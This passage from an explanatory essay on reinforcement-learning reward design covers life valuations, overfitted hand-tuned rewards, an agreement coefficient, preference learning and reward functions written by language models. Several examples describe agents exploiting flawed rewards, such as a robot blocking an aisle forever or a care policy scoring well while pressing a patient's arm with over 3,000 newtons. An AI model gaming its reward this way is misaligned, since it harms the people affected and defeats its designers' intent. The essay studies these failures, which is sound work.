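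Another question is how much to value different people's lives. In 2024 the Consumer Product Safety Commission decided to value children's lives at twice the adult figure, or about $26 million. It withdrew the guidance in February 2026. In its notice, the agency said that the evidence came from only a few surveys, that the value would halve on a person's 18th birthday, and that the higher figure could make the agency seem to be inflating benefits to get the rules it wanted. An earlier attempt to discount the lives of people over 65 caused an outcry in 2003.

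For the warehouse robot, this dispute matters less than the accident data. The same notice mentions a median of about $7 million from studies of actual markets. Replacing that figure with $26 million moves the break-even point only from one collision in 3,000 trips to one in 4,000. If one collision in 100 were fatal instead of one in 10,000, the break-even point would move to about one collision in 77,000 trips.

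### What happens when designers tune by watching the agent

A designer could instead train the robot and adjust the numbers until it behaves. Booth, Knox and colleagues tested this approach in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, using a simple game called Hungry Thirsty. The agent moves around a small grid with food in one corner and water in another, and should spend as many of its 200 steps as possible not hungry. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. The reward function consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

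The researchers trained agents on 5,196 such reward functions and ranked the functions by how long the agents went without hunger. They then changed the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 and ranked the functions again. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.07, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. With one reward function, agents spent about 13,000 steps of their training without hunger when the discount factor was 0.99 and about 94,000 when it was 0.8. A reward function that works well may therefore suit only the settings its designer used.

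Booth and colleagues also gave 30 people with experience in reinforcement learning an hour to train the best agent they could. Sixteen submitted a reward function whose best policy failed at the task in some layouts of the grid. One participant gave −1 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for only hungry, −0.35 for only thirsty and 1 for neither. The best policy under these rewards is to stay at the water and drink forever, even though their ranking of the four conditions seems reasonable. Drinking earns 0.3 per step, while an agent that walks to the food may become thirsty on the way and get −1 per step.

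Most participants (83%) chose numbers by judging how good each condition was, and only 30% mentioned rewards adding up over time. Comparing the returns of two whole episodes, one spent drinking and one spent alternating between eating and drinking, would have exposed the error. Almost all participants (97%) also made the problem harder than necessary by adding guidance to the reward. A reward of 1 for every step without hunger would have worked with any of the available algorithms.

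The study also found that 15 of 22 participants overfitted, meaning that they discarded a reward function that did much better than their final choice with at least one of three standard algorithms. This test is rather strict. Participants tried about four reward functions each, so to pass, a typical final choice could not do much worse in any of about nine comparisons, some of them with algorithms the participant may not have used.

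### A score for agreement with people

Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, propose a number that tells designers how well a reward function matches people's rankings. A person compares pairs of trajectories, or of gambles among trajectories, and the designer checks whether the expected returns put each pair in the same order. The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient is

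(P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y)),

where P is the number of pairs in the same order and Q the number in the opposite order. X counts pairs that tie only under the reward function, and Y counts pairs that tie only for the person. The coefficient is 1 if every pair agrees and −1 if every pair is reversed.

The warehouse robot's first reward function gets two of its three pairs right and one wrong, so it scores (2 − 1)/3 = 0.33. The parcel robot's returns of 10, 0 and −50 get all three right and score 1. But if the person also ranks the clumsy robot's gamble, placing it below idling, one of the six pairs is wrong and the score falls to 0.67. The coefficient can therefore reveal a wrong attitude to risk only if the comparisons include gambles.

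The score also weights every pair equally. Twelve trajectories make 66 pairs, so a reward function that gets only one pair wrong scores 0.97, even if that pair compares a crash with a parked robot. A designer should check which pairs the reward function gets wrong as well as the score.

Muslimani and colleagues tested the coefficient on 11 people who work with reinforcement learning, again using Hungry Thirsty. Each participant saw a ranking of 12 trajectories and repeatedly chose between two reward functions. Without the coefficient, 65% of their choices were the function that trained better agents. This rose to 93% with the coefficient, and to 95% with both the coefficient and a chart of the rankings. Their average rating of the workload fell from 3.19 to below 2 on a seven-point scale.

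The participants had an easier job than most designers, because they only had to choose between finished reward functions. The ranking came from the game's true score, so it had none of the inconsistencies of a person's answers, and the study didn't count the time a person would need to produce a ranking.

*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* describes a harder test, in which 11 practitioners set eight reward weights for Lunar Lander to match an expert's choices between video clips. Agents trained on the resulting reward functions landed on the pad 63% of the time if the designers had seen the coefficient and 20% if they hadn't. With five or six people in each group, the size of the benefit is very uncertain. Seeing the coefficient saved little work, since those designers adjusted the weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 for the others.

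### Learning the reward from choices

If people can say which of two clips they prefer, a program can fit the reward function to their answers, so nobody has to set weights by hand. The usual method assumes that people tend to choose the clip with the higher total reward, and it adjusts the learned rewards until they predict the choices well. Roy (2024), in *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, surveys this and other approaches and concludes that none suits every task.

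But people also consider what will happen after a clip ends. Someone who chooses vegetables over ice cream may dislike vegetables but want to be healthy. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* uses a three-state example to show how much damage mistaking a means for an end can do.

The warehouse robot can stand in for the paper's agent. In the first state, it is among the shelves and earns 0 per step, with a 1% chance each step of reaching the packing station with a bin. In the second, it stands at the station, blocking the aisle, and earns −1. In the third, it hands over the bin and earns 100, then returns to the shelves. A full round takes 102 steps on average and earns 99, or about 0.97 per step.

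Now suppose the learned reward for standing at the station is 1 instead of −1, an error of 2 points on a scale where a delivery is worth 100. Standing there forever earns 1 per step. Handing over the bin earns 100, but the robot then spends about 100 steps at the shelves, so the whole round averages 0.99 per step. The best policy under the learned reward is therefore to stand there forever, blocking the aisle, which is the worst possible policy under the true reward.

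Learning from choices can produce much larger errors. People who watch very short clips will prefer the one that ends with the robot at the station, because a delivery is about to follow. The paper proves that if people choose this way and the program compares single moves, the learned reward becomes the long-term value of each state. In the example, standing at the station becomes worth 97 more than being at the shelves, and handing over the bin worth 99 more, so the robot never hands over a bin.

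A task is vulnerable to this when its best state is hard to return to and a valuable stepping stone is easy to stay on. The paper's example is a hypothetical AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder, which could keep assigning patients the first, easiest exercise and never cure them. Real choices will rarely fit the proof's assumptions exactly, but the agent that stayed on the ladder in Montezuma's Revenge behaved the same way.

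More comparisons of the same kind wouldn't help, because the program misinterprets all of them. If the problem is instead careless answers, a different training objective may help. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* trains rewards on a smoothed version of the coefficient, and proves that, in an idealised limit, a moderate share of wrong answers doesn't change the best solution. Knox and colleagues point out that nobody can fully check a learned reward without already knowing the true one. But a designer can still calculate the returns it gives for a success, an idle day, a crash, and the robot that waits at the station all day.

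### Treating the written reward as a clue

In 2017, Hadfield-Menell and others proposed inverse reward design, which treats the reward function a designer writes as evidence about the goal instead of a definition of it. The program infers which true goals could have led a sensible designer to write that function for the situations they had in mind. Booth and colleagues' study supports treating reward functions this way. Of the 30 participants' reward functions, 25 were valid when food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 14 were valid when food and water were in opposite corners.

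*Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) builds on the idea by having the designer write a separate reward function for each environment. The program then combines these into a probability distribution over possible true rewards. In the paper's experiments, people wrote reward functions for navigation tasks on a grid, and the researchers compared this method with writing one reward function for all the environments at once.

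Such a distribution can make an agent cautious in unfamiliar situations if the agent also follows a risk-averse rule. Suppose the warehouse designer tested only dry aisles, so the written rewards are no guide to wet floors. The true reward for crossing a wet patch might be anything from −10 to 10, with an average of 0, and a detour loses 1 point. A robot that maximises the average reward crosses the patch, while one that guards against the worst plausible reward takes the detour.

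That rule can also bring back the timid error. If every route contains something the designer never tested, every route has a bad worst case, and the robot stays at the shelves unless idling looks equally bad. The method also requires knowing which environments the designer had in mind. If the designer considered wet floors but assigned them the wrong number, the program will treat that number as good evidence.

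### Can language models write the reward?

Since 2023, researchers have increasingly used language models to write reward functions as code. The model reads a description of the task and proposes several candidates. A program trains a policy on each, and the model uses the results to revise the best one. In one run reported in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, a language model wrote eight reward functions for a robot arm that had to press a button. The policy trained on the best one succeeded 89% of the time, and the policy trained on the worst never succeeded.

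This process automates trial and error, so it may produce the same overfitting that Booth and colleagues found. The later rounds mainly adjust the weights in a sum, much as human designers do. The paper compared six published methods and tested 30 design choices, and only four clearly helped.

There is little evidence on whether these models put success, idling and a crash in the right order. The benchmark grades the behaviour of trained policies, and a policy can behave well under a reward function that ranks a crash above idling, as the *CaRL* car did. One of the methods, CARD, checks before training that a candidate reward function scores successful trajectories above failed ones. The warehouse robot's first reward function would pass this check, because a delivery scores 26 and a collision −7. The check would miss the fault because it doesn't include the parked robot, which scores −12,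 lower than a collision.

A high score can also hide serious harm. In a simulated care task, a robot had to scratch a patient's itch. One policy trained on a reward written by a language model earned at least 75% of the benchmark's own reward, but at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms. The benchmark's reward, which people wrote, was therefore flawed too.

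Watching the results may not reveal such errors. Two of the researchers watched videos of the trained policies and judged whether the robot had completed its task. Their judgments correlated with the benchmark's score at 0.78 on simple manipulation tasks, but only at 0.36 on the care tasks, where success depends on forces that a video doesn't show. Two raters are too few for precise figures. A language model judging from the same videos would also lack information about those forces.

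Before any training, a designer could add the missing comparison with little effort by running each candidate reward function on recorded successes, idle episodes and crashes, then calculating p*. The recordings would have to include contact forces, and a person would still have to decide what risk is acceptable.
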